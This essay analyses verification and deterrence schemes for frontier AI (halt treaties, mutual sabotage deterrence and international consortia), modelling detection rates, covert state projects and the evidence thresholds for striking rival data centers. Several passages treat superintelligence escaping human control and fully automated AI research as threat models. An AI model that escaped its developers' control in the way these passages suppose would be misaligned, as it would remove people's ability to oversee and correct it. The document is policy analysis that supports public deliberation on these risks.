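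The AI draft could make such inspections harder to get, because its Executive Council must approve them by consensus. On their own, these rules would let the United States or China veto an inspection of its own territory. Both could still investigate with their own intelligence agencies, which the draft encourages, but smaller members would be left with conflicting accounts from two great powers.

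A refusal to admit inspectors doesn't prove much either, because a state with ordinary military secrets may behave in the same way as a state hiding a violation. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more, so in February 1993 the agency asked to see two undeclared waste sites. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and the next month announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq, however, obstructed inspectors for years after destroying nearly all its banned weapons.

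Disputes over suspected violations can also outlast the time available to respond. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and the two governments argued about the missile's range until the United States left the treaty in 2019. A covert AI project moving at half the normal pace could get through most of its six years during a dispute that long.

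False accusations add up. Suppose the United States and China each make one serious false accusation a year, and each accusation has a 5% chance of ending the treaty. Over 20 years there would be 40 accusations, and the treaty's chance of surviving them would be:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

If each country made one only every five years, the chance would be 66%. A detection system that caught more cheaters but tripled false accusations could therefore shorten the treaty's life.

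### Leaving out of fear

A government might leave a treaty because it fears that a rival is cheating, even if it doesn't suspect a particular site. How long this fear should last depends on how good the search is. Suppose a government initially sees a 20% chance that its rival has a covert project. If such a project has a 30% chance of being discovered each year, five years without a discovery should lower that estimate to 4%. If the annual chance of discovery is 5%, the estimate should fall only to 16%, so weak detection leaves honest members almost as suspicious as they were when the treaty began.

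Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves. Withdrawing would also free everyone else to build it, so a government would have to be quite sure of the cheating before withdrawal made it safer. But a government that expects others to withdraw has a reason to go first, and it may want chips and researchers ready for a withdrawal.

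A treaty can fail even with good verification. Astral Codex Ten gives two examples of how quickly arms control can collapse: Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid the war in Ukraine, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. When the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was complying with the deal's limits.

The detection rate also affects whether anyone cheats in the first place. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a state won't cheat if the chance of detection times the penalty is greater than the expected gain. At a 30% yearly discovery rate, a six-year project has an 88% chance of getting caught, so a penalty would deter a cheater who considered it only about a seventh as bad as the prize is good. At a 5% yearly rate, the penalty would have to be nearly three times as bad as the prize is good. If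 the prize is lasting world dominance, it is hard to think of a sanction that large.

The argument also depends on other countries believing the evidence when they catch a cheater. If inspectors have already raised a dozen false alarms, the cheater can claim that the real violation is another false alarm.

### Slower for everyone, or only for the honest?

Supporters of an imperfect treaty can point out that it delays dangerous AI even if someone cheats seriously and nobody notices. In the example, a covert project at half the normal pace produces dangerous AI in six years. Without a treaty, several companies racing each other would get there in three. The extra three years would give researchers more time to learn how to control such systems. The delay is longer if nobody cheats or if members catch the cheater in time.

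The reply is that the treaty gives the lead to whoever is most willing to cheat. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Suppose that both countries sign, the United States stops and China secretly continues at half the normal pace. After six years China would have made three years' progress and would be two and a half years ahead. If the United States cheated in the same way while China stopped, the American lead would grow from six months to three and a half years.

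The two sides probably aren't equally tempted to run a secret project. If an open society's projects have a 30% chance of coming to light each year and a closed society's only 5%, the open society has a 12% chance of hiding one for six years and the closed society has a 74% chance. But the gap may be smaller than Americans tend to think. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before the Pentagon acknowledged its existence.

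Which argument is stronger depends mainly on what one fears. Scher and colleagues expect that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would escape human control, no matter who built it. In that case a lead would not benefit the cheater, and what matters is delay. A secret project might be more dangerous than an open one, since fewer people could check its work. But someone who thinks the builder would stay in control, and mainly fears a rival's dominance, has good reason to reject a treaty with a 40% chance of missing a six-year project.

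Plan A is partly an attempt to satisfy both groups. If lawful projects advance at a fifth of the normal pace and a hidden one at a tenth, the hidden project falls further behind every year. But the lawful projects would also be moving toward the danger, and they need far more chips than a halt would allow. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this extra computing power "dry tinder," because companies could quickly use it for unrestricted AI research if the deal collapsed.

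## What happens to sabotage deterrence if states misread each other's progress?

A halt treaty sets a numerical limit that inspectors can check. Sabotage deterrence has no agreed limit and usually no inspectors, so each government has to judge from outside how close its rival is to superintelligence and then decide whether to attack. A government that misjudges this could wait too long and let the rival finish, or attack a data center that posed no threat.

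### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if only one state had superintelligence, it could invent weapons faster than others could respond and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the AI, other countries would be in danger too. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

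Rivals also have the means to sabotage an AI project, because frontier AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of chips in large buildings and most AI companies have poor security. A rival could begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then bomb the data center, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step on this escalation ladder gives the other side a chance to back down. If both governments expect this, neither should make a serious bid for dominance, and both have a reason to negotiate.

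Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. MAIM threatens to act before the harm happens, so it depends on an estimate of the rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to watch each other's chips, computing power and data centers, and what AI scientists are working on. They also name a *red line* beyond which a state should expect sabotage. This line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They chose it because a country that automated its research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing the next generation of AI. He thinks this would probably take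 months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

### What the chips don't show

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that chips and data centers are poor proxies for progress. He cites DeepSeek as a company whose progress surprised people who were watching hardware. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design. Arnold wants governments to track algorithms, data efficiency, talent and energy as well.

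Tracking more indicators would help, but because algorithms are so hard to observe, a longer list might have more gaps.

Development is also spread across at least a dozen American frontier labs by Arnold's count, some with several sites. He thinks China probably has the easier job of monitoring its rival, since American companies are easier to infiltrate. American analysts can study the models that Chinese firms release openly, but those may not be the firms' best. The United States might therefore have to either act on weaker evidence than China would or accept a greater risk of missing a Chinese advance.

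Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are so large and give off so much heat that a state can't easily put them underground. This is a good answer to the worry about a hidden campus of 100,000 chips, at least while frontier AI still needs one. But it doesn't address Arnold's example of the cloud service, in which the United States could see the chips. It also doesn't help detect an intelligence recursion in a known data center, because the recursion could pass for ordinary chatbot traffic.

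Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might later spread their work across many sites or hide it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to help once AI needs less computing power or less centralization. Arnold responds that these tools don't exist yet and might come too late.

### A red line that is hard to see

AI development moves in small steps, unlike a missile launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances so gradually that no one step seems to justify an attack. If AI does half of a company's research this year, 60% next year and 75% the year after, there is no obvious point at which a foreign government should act.

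MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft halt treaty, gives further reasons for doubt. A model trained to be a better programmer will probably be better at AI research too, so a line based on dangerous capabilities would also catch ordinary commercial products. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make a finished model much more capable by giving it better tools. Foreign spies are unlikely to know when a company is crossing the line if its own staff may not.

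Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has published exactly when NATO would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

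These examples show that a threat can work without a precise trigger, but in both, the uncertainty is about how the defender would respond. Everyone would notice if the power grid went down, and radar can follow an aircraft. Under MAIM, the defender may not know that anything has happened, so the reply leaves Abecassis's objection about monitoring mostly unanswered.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. This works only if the rival recognizes the sabotage. Large training runs often break down, so a company might mistake a covert attack for an ordinary failure, or the reverse. Open sabotage is a clearer warning but is more likely to provoke retaliation.

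Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular because a state would have to threaten an attack over something it can't detect until it has used the threat to get inspections. It could threaten to attack something else if the rival refuses inspections, but he thinks this would look like blackmail and that states would have reason to resist it.

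Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with spying and gradually develop into verification. That would break the circle if spies could see enough to make the first threats credible. But Arnold points out that spying may itself increase tensions. A spy who reports on a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival can't tell which the spy came for. An AI company's secrets might be worth more to a competitor than to an analyst. During the Cold War, the superpowers tacitly tolerated some spying, but botched missions still sometimes caused dangerous confrontations.

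### Would there be time to respond?

Spies gain little by detecting that a project has crossed a line if superintelligence arrives soon afterward. Abecassis thinks automated research could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months to years to reach superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time.

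This reply addresses the objection, but a few months is very different from a few years. Suppose a rival needs four months to climb the escalation ladder, with a month at each step to attack, assess the damage and wait for an answer. To finish in time, it has to detect the recursion at least four months before superintelligence arrives. The table shows its chances of detecting it that early.

| Time from recursion to superintelligence | Detected in time, at 5% a month | Detected in time, at 20% a month |
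|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 10% | 36% |
| 12 months | 34% | 83% |
| 24 months | 64% | 99% |

If the recursion takes two years, even fairly weak intelligence will probably be enough to detect it in time. If it takes six months, the rival will probably act too late, even with a 20% monthly chance of detection. The rival could go straight to bombing, but this would give up the gradual warnings that are supposed to make MAIM stable. A sudden leap in capability would have the same effect.

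Delaney points out that if a recursion takes many years, rivals have time to copy or steal what the leader has made, and the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. Sabotage deterrence makes most sense when progress is fast enough to frighten rivals but slow enough for them to detect. It isn't obvious how wide that range of speeds is.

Both sides of this debate see some merit in drawing the line earlier. Hendrycks and Khoja say that better transparency would let states enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which are the things outsiders can observe best. But states would then give up many of the benefits of AI, and a government might have to threaten a chip factory whose products would mostly have gone to ordinary businesses.

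### Whether other approaches have the same problem

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, also criticized MAIM in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They worried, among other things, that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but say it is a danger of any race to superintelligence. They argue that a frightened government might attack even if no one had named the policy, and that MAIM would at least add talks, agreed steps and verification.

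Pointing out that the alternatives share the problem doesn't give any state better intelligence, and whether they share it equally depends on what governments would do without MAIM. If they would attack anyway, talking about red lines beforehand should reduce mistakes. But Wildeford and Delaney note that most people currently regard AI training as legitimate and missile attacks on data centers as outrageous. If that attitude would otherwise hold governments back, teaching them to treat a rival's research as an act of war could lead them to attack.

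Delaney has since put rough numbers on the chain of events, with China responding to an American project. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

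0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 25%

These are one researcher's guesses, but Delaney thinks there is a substantial chance that something like MAIM will happen, even though he had earlier co-written a critique of it. He doubts that China would act in time, partly because many influential people there are skeptical that current methods lead to superintelligence. A government that didn't believe in superintelligence could fail to be alarmed even if its spies saw everything an American company was doing.

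### How much evidence a strike requires

A simple calculation shows why misreading a rival is so dangerous when the stakes are high. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is close to superintelligence, *s* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds and *C* the cost of striking, in the same units as *L*. A state that weighs only these things strikes when:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

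or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*s* × *L*).

If *s* = 0.5, *C* = 10 and *L* = 100, the state strikes when it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is close. If it thinks the loss would be ten times as bad (*L* = 1,000), the threshold falls to 2%. If states struck when the chance was exactly 2%, 49 out of 50 strikes would hit a rival that wasn't close.

The evidence needed differs just as much. Suppose the government starts with a 1% estimate that its rival is close. Raising that to 20% takes evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the rival is close as if it isn't, while raising it to 2% takes evidence only about twice as likely. Signs as weak as guards, tunnels and a ban on photographs could be enough to reach 2%, and several reports that all came from one unreliable informant certainly could.

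The threshold also depends on the other quantities.

| Situation | *s* | *L* | *C* | Strikes when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious but limited loss | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| Loss of independence | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10 | 2% |
| The same, but sabotage rarely works | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10% |
| The same, but striking costs half as much | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 1% |
| The same, but the rival would retaliate heavily | 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | 20% |

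The assumption that sabotage works half the time may be too optimistic. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, which he admits are a small sample, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

The harm from striking, *C*, is harder to estimate because it includes the risk of a war between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of starting a war, and the war would be as bad as the rival's success. Then *C* is 10% of *L*, and with *s* = 0.5 the threshold is 20% however large *L* is. High stakes make weak evidence sufficient only if leaders think losing the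 race would be much worse than the war they might start, or that the war is very unlikely.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) draws a similar contrast with a nuclear standoff. It models countries deciding whether to rush ahead with AGI, which is a different decision from bombing a data center, but its nuclear formula is useful here. If π is the chance of destroying a rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the fixed cost of attacking, a first strike makes sense only if the gain is greater than:

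(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

With *I* = 10 and π = 0.5, the gain has to exceed 120 if *D* is 100, and 1,020 if *D* is 1,000. More destructive weapons give a state a stronger reason to wait, because it will probably survive if it doesn't attack. But in an AI race, a state that waits may lose everything, so higher stakes can push it toward attacking.

### Waiting for better information

The strike formula treats the decision as now or never. A government could usually also wait and learn more. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that its rival is close, with *s* = 0.5, *L* = 1,000 and *C* = 10. The expected gain from striking today is:

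0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 15

If it could first find out the truth, it would pay the cost of a strike only when the rival really was close:

0.05 × (0.5 × 1,000 − 10) = 24.5

Waiting is better if the government learns the truth while sabotage would still work. The government should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of learning the truth in time is above 15 ÷ 24.5, or about 61%, and strike immediately if it thinks the chance is lower. The same evidence about a rival could lead a government to wait or to strike, depending on how much warning time it expects.

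This supports the measures that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend. Inspections and regular talks could prevent attacks even if they didn't settle whether the rival was close, as long as each government expected to find out in time. Hardening a data center could provoke an attack, because a rival whose spies report that a company will move its chips into a bunker next spring may conclude that it has to attack this winter.

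*Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that advanced AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stops working, even if no one intends to provoke a crisis. States would then have only missile threats left, and the paper considers that situation dangerously unstable.

### Pressure to strike first

Arnold describes a spiral in which each government reasons that its rival will attack if it thinks the government is close to superintelligence, so the government had better attack first. Adding the fear of being attacked to the strike formula shows how this might work. Let *r* be the chance that the rival is about to attack, *k* the chance that striking first would prevent it and *H* the harm the attack would do. The state now strikes when:

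*p* × *s* × *L* + *r* × *k* × *H* > *C*

Suppose *H* is 50 and *k* is 0.5 in the earlier case where *L* was 100 and the threshold was 20%. If the state thinks the chance of an attack, *r*, is 20%, the new term is 5 and the threshold drops to 10%. Its rival can work this out too, and now has more reason to fear a strike and to prepare one. If those preparations raise *r* to 40%, the new term is 10, which equals the cost of striking. The state would then attack even if it was almost sure that its rival was far from superintelligence.

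However, the spiral depends heavily on *k*, which may be small. A nuclear first strike aims at the weapons that the other side would use to retaliate. Bombing a data center destroys chips but leaves the rival with its missiles and most of its hackers, so it wouldn't prevent the attack that the state fears. If *k* is near zero, the extra pressure nearly disappears. The pressure would be greater if the first strike also hit military forces, or if the rival's cyberattacks depended on AI running in the bombed data center, which becomes more plausible as AI does more hacking.

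The threat of sabotage is meant to slow a project down, but it could speed it up. A government that can't prevent an attack might try to finish its project before the attack comes, for example by cutting safety tests.

### Reasons to hide

Sabotage deterrence also gives states a reason to look less advanced than they are. Arnold expects secrecy, more aggressive counterespionage and perhaps disinformation, some of it written by AI. He calls this rational for the state that does it, though it destabilizes the arrangement. If rivals catch a state understating its progress, they have little reason to believe it later when it truthfully says it has stopped.

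Whether a state should hide a project or give it up depends on its chance of getting away with it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observe that a state which halts its AI program bears nearly the same cost as a victim of sabotage, because either way it loses the program. A state that halts loses it for certain. One that goes ahead loses it only if its rival notices in time and the sabotage works. With a six-month recursion and a 20% monthly chance of detection, the earlier table gives a 36% chance of detection in time, so with *s* = 0.5 the chance of losing the program is:

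0.36 × 0.5 = 18%

An 82% chance of finishing is unlikely to deter a government that badly wants superintelligence, so the threat has to include something worse than losing the program, such as wider war. Abecassis makes this point too, and thinks adding such a threat turns a fairly stable kind of deterrence into a much more dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that continues its AI project. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centers, leaving less for research, and it might choose less risky ways to develop AI. They also say that a state that hardens its project and refuses transparency would give others ample confirmation of its hostile intentions.

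The claim about costs is reasonable, but the claim about intentions is much weaker. A state with no plan to dominate anyone may harden its data centers because it fears sabotage or wants to keep criminals from stealing its models. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors similarly misled other governments.

The same disagreement appears in practical advice. Delaney notes that someone who wants MAIM to work might advise AI companies not to aim for the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what they are doing and sabotage it without missiles. But weak security also lets others steal the models. Wildeford and Delaney describe an opposite strategy, in which the United States hardens its data centers, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination. In the strike calculation, retaliation raises the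 threshold for attacking from 2% to 20%, which would protect innocent projects and real bids for dominance equally.

### What intelligence would justify a strike

These calculations have entered policy debate. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, worked on national security in the Obama administration. Futurism covered the proposal in early September under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026).

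Stokes wants the U.S. government to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on the data centers that train and run Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has it. At an event in September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. They would also have to decide which buildings to attack and with which weapons, and estimate how likely a general war would be. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to bomb data centers over what they might do in the future.

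It is sensible to ask what intelligence would justify an attack, because a government that sets this threshold for *p* in advance is less likely to act on a rumor in a crisis. But CNAS also gives two reasons to set the threshold high. First, the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor an observable one, so agencies may never get clear evidence. Second, AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and it might fail. If so, the loss from China's success is closer to 100 than to 1,000, and a 2% suspicion is far from enough to justify an attack.

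China would also see American planning. Chinese leaders who read that Washington is considering preventive strikes have more reason to disperse or conceal their data centers, which would make the intelligence Stokes wants harder to collect. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China, which could help. The two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told officials to set up further talks.

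Another recommendation is to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a rival's model is arguably a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft is also a much better response to uncertain evidence than bombing, because if the rival turns out to have nothing special, the thieves have only caused a diplomatic quarrel and perhaps lost a source.

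### Large data centers as targets

Iran has already shown that states can attack data centers. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a target list naming dozens of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies. Balents calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers in military history.

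Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli campaign against it, not trying to stop an AI project. The attack therefore doesn't show that governments will behave as MAIM predicts, but it does show that a government may hit data centers without knowing or caring what their chips are doing. If an owner gives inspectors a full account of a site's work, that may reduce the danger of mistaken sabotage, but it won't remove the site from a list like Iran's.

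Large, visible sites make it easier for rivals to see that a project exists, which should reduce wild guesses about hidden ones. But they also make sabotage more likely to succeed, which lowers the threshold for striking. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but this also gives rivals less reason to hold back. In the earlier table, halving the attacker's losses from a strike cut the evidence needed from 2% to 1%.

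A country could spread its AI project across many smaller sites. A single attack would then achieve less, so rivals would need stronger evidence to justify one. But they would find it harder to follow the country's progress and might assume it is further ahead than it is.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on ways to make a rival's progress less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasizes resilience and seeks to avoid disrupting American technological progress. If a country could withstand a rival's head start, the loss *L* might fall from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold for striking would rise from 2% to 20% without any better intelligence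 about the rival. This works only if the rival stays in control of its AI, because withstanding a rival's lead does little to reduce the loss from a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control.

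## What happens to a consortium monopoly if a rival project stays hidden?

A country can also guard against a rival's lead by staying ahead, alone or as part of a group. A consortium monopoly bans other frontier projects, as a halt treaty does, but the consortium keeps building. Because a hidden rival has to catch up with a consortium that is still advancing, the consortium can miss some cheating without disaster.

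### Four designs

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years that includes a joint international laboratory called GUARD. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research nonprofit Forethought, models its project on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. Another 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would put most frontier computing under an international body and also let member states shut down dangerous work themselves.

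| Design | Who may build | What stops outsiders | How members would find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One secure facility, or a few linked labs | A ban on other training above 10²⁴ FLOP, plus chip export controls | Cloud companies track training runs; a directory lists chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | A joint laboratory, GUARD | A ban above 10²⁷ FLOP and licenses above 10²⁵ | Satellites, aircraft, power monitoring and a chip register |
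| Forethought | Companies under contract to a project founded by the US and eight allies | Members need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP; outsiders who exceed it lose AI trade | Left open |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence | A few facilities under an international body | Loss of access to AI and chips, remote off-switches and, as a last resort, strikes by individual states | Chip tracking from the factory, plus each member's own monitoring |

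Hausenloy and colleagues call computing power "easily detectable and already monitored", but they also say that the AI chips on sale are untracked. Their plan relies on cloud companies, which know how large their customers' training runs are. That could catch a startup renting chips, but no cloud company would be there to report a government using its own data center. The limit is also low enough that a very small data center could break it. They expect that better algorithms will force the limit lower over time, which would make hidden projects even harder to find.

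According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* includes no whistleblower protections, interviews or monitoring of researchers' jobs. It would therefore have few other ways to detect a site too small to stand out from the air. Forethought says that countries must "verifiably" stay below the limit but doesn't explain how anyone would verify it.

The multi-sovereign proposal discusses hidden rivals in the most detail. It accepts that states often cheat on treaties undetected, but argues that the consortium doesn't need perfect enforcement, because a hidden project will be too far behind to matter if the consortium controls most of the world's computing power. Whether that is true depends on how long the consortium's lead lasts.

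### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the consortium leads by *L* years of progress at the normal, unrestricted pace. As in the treaty calculation, the hidden rival moves at a fraction *f* of that pace, and the consortium moves at a fraction *g*. The rival gains *f* − *g* each year, so if *f* is greater than *g*, it catches up after:

*L* ÷ (*f* − *g*) years

If the consortium leads by two years and moves at a tenth of the normal pace, a rival moving at three-tenths of the normal pace (*f* = 0.3) would take 2 ÷ (0.3 − 0.1) = 10 years to catch up, and a rival with *f* = 0.6 would take 4 years.

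| Rival's pace (*f*) | Two-year lead, consortium stopped | Two-year lead, *g* = 0.1 | Two-year lead, *g* = 0.25 | Six-month lead, *g* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 years | 20 years | Never catches up | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 6.7 years | 10 years | 40 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.6 | 3.3 years | 4 years | 5.7 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 2 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 years | 7 months |

Slow progress by the consortium helps a lot against a slow rival but very little against a fast one. Moving at a tenth of the normal pace instead of stopping adds ten years at *f* = 0.2 and eight months at *f* = 0.6.

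These times are also how long other countries have to find the rival. At the 14% yearly discovery rate suggested by the history of secret weapons programs, a rival has a 22% chance of staying hidden for the 10 years it needs at *f* = 0.3, and a 55% chance for the 4 years it needs at *f* = 0.6.

A two-year lead is hard to get. If computing power and better algorithms together multiply effective compute by 13.5 each year, as estimated earlier, a two-year lead is a gap of about 180-fold. Forethought wants the consortium to fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, which at that rate would add between 5 and 11 months to its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the US leads by six months, so a US-led consortium without China would have a total lead of roughly a year to a year and a half.

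The formula also treats both paces as constant. If AI takes over the research, whoever has more chips could quickly get far ahead, which would favor a consortium that had most of them. But the consortium would have to let its AI improve itself at full speed, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons for having a consortium.

A lead also protects better against domination than against accidents. Suppose dangerous AI is three years of normal progress ahead of the consortium and five years ahead of the rival. At *f* = 0.6, the rival builds it in a little over eight years, while the consortium, moving at a tenth of the normal pace, would take 30. Even if the consortium were still ahead then, its lead would help against a runaway AI only if its own systems could contain it.

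### Spending the lead on safety

Under MAGIC, the consortium would stop building if it couldn't prove its systems safe, and would wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. While it waits, *g* is zero, and its lead shrinks by *f* years each year. Against a rival with *f* = 0.6, a three-year stop cuts a two-year lead by 1.8 years. If the consortium then resumes at a tenth of the normal pace, the rival catches up in about five months. With *f* = 0.3, the same stop cuts the lead by 0.9 years, and the rival needs another five and a half years to catch up.

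*Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, argues that a global cap on computing would let the consortium do its research without getting drawn into a race. That is right if the cap keeps *f* close to zero. But the consortium can't measure the pace of a project it hasn't found. If it stopped for three years, it might lose none of its lead or nearly all of it, and for most of that time it might not be able to tell which was happening.

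Shorter pauses use up much less of the lead. A six-month pause reduces it by 0.3 years at *f* = 0.6 and by 0.15 years at *f* = 0.3. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI is rapidly improving itself.

Under Forethought's proposal, the consortium would use larger training runs to build an early lead, then use that lead for such pauses later. AGI would arrive sooner, but the consortium would be able to stop and start development. People who think safety research mainly needs more years would probably reject this trade, but those who think the most useful research has to wait for more advanced AI might accept it.

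### When a member copies the work

A consortium trains its members' scientists in the most advanced methods in the world, and any member country could use that knowledge in a secret program at home. A halt treaty doesn't create this risk, because its members have no shared frontier project to copy.

British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, but Congress cut off most cooperation in 1946. In January 1947 a few British ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, which was tested in 1952. Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists Britain had sent to the project, had also given the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that an organization can keep secrets with enough motivation and resources, but it kept them from the public much better than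 from the Soviet Union.

Multinational projects have leaked as well. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium of Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

How much an AI project gains from copying depends on what it copies. At the earlier growth rates, a project with a two-year lead has about 20 times as much computing power and methods that are nine times as efficient. If a member copied all the methods, the gap in computing would still leave it about 14 months behind. With *f* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.1, it would catch up in under six years instead of ten.

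Copying the finished model would immediately close the gap in capability, except for any lead the consortium had gained in the time since it finished that model. A thief with *f* greater than *g* would then start to pull ahead, though it would probably have fewer chips to run the model on.

The designs include precautions against leaks. MAGIC's scientists would see only parts of the work, and would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives and a ban on similar jobs after they left. The consortium would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries. Forethought's design would encrypt each model and divide it among the nine founders, if this is technically feasible, so that unlocking it would take two-thirds of them. The encryption is meant mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, and would do little to stop a scientist from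 leaving with knowledge of a better training method.

Membership could also make a covert program harder to recognize. Forethought's draft treaty gives members the right to buy frontier chips, so a member's large chip orders wouldn't be suspicious in themselves. The member's scientists would also have good reason to know the consortium's methods. Inspectors would have to find out how the country was using the chips and the knowledge.

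A cheating member could use the consortium's safeguards to help its own project. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the data centers. The multi-sovereign proposal would let perhaps 30% of members switch off computing facilities. These powers protect against a consortium that has become dangerous, but a member with a secret project gains *f* years on the consortium for every year it keeps the consortium's facilities shut down. It could justify the shutdown with safety concerns it sincerely holds, so the other members might never suspect its real motive.

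### Countries left outside

The monopoly gives excluded countries a reason to hide their AI projects. Forethought assumes the United States wouldn't accept China as a founder, so its plan leaves China out at first. China could join later, but the United States would hold 52% of the equity, and votes are based on equity. A government that finds this unacceptable would lose access to AI trade if it built openly, so it could build in secret and hope to keep that access.

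The Baruch Plan, the first proposal of this kind, failed partly for such reasons. It would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs until international control was working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan while secretly working on its own bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet test, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb the following month. The Americans knew the Soviet Union was trying to build one, but greatly overestimated how long their lead would last.

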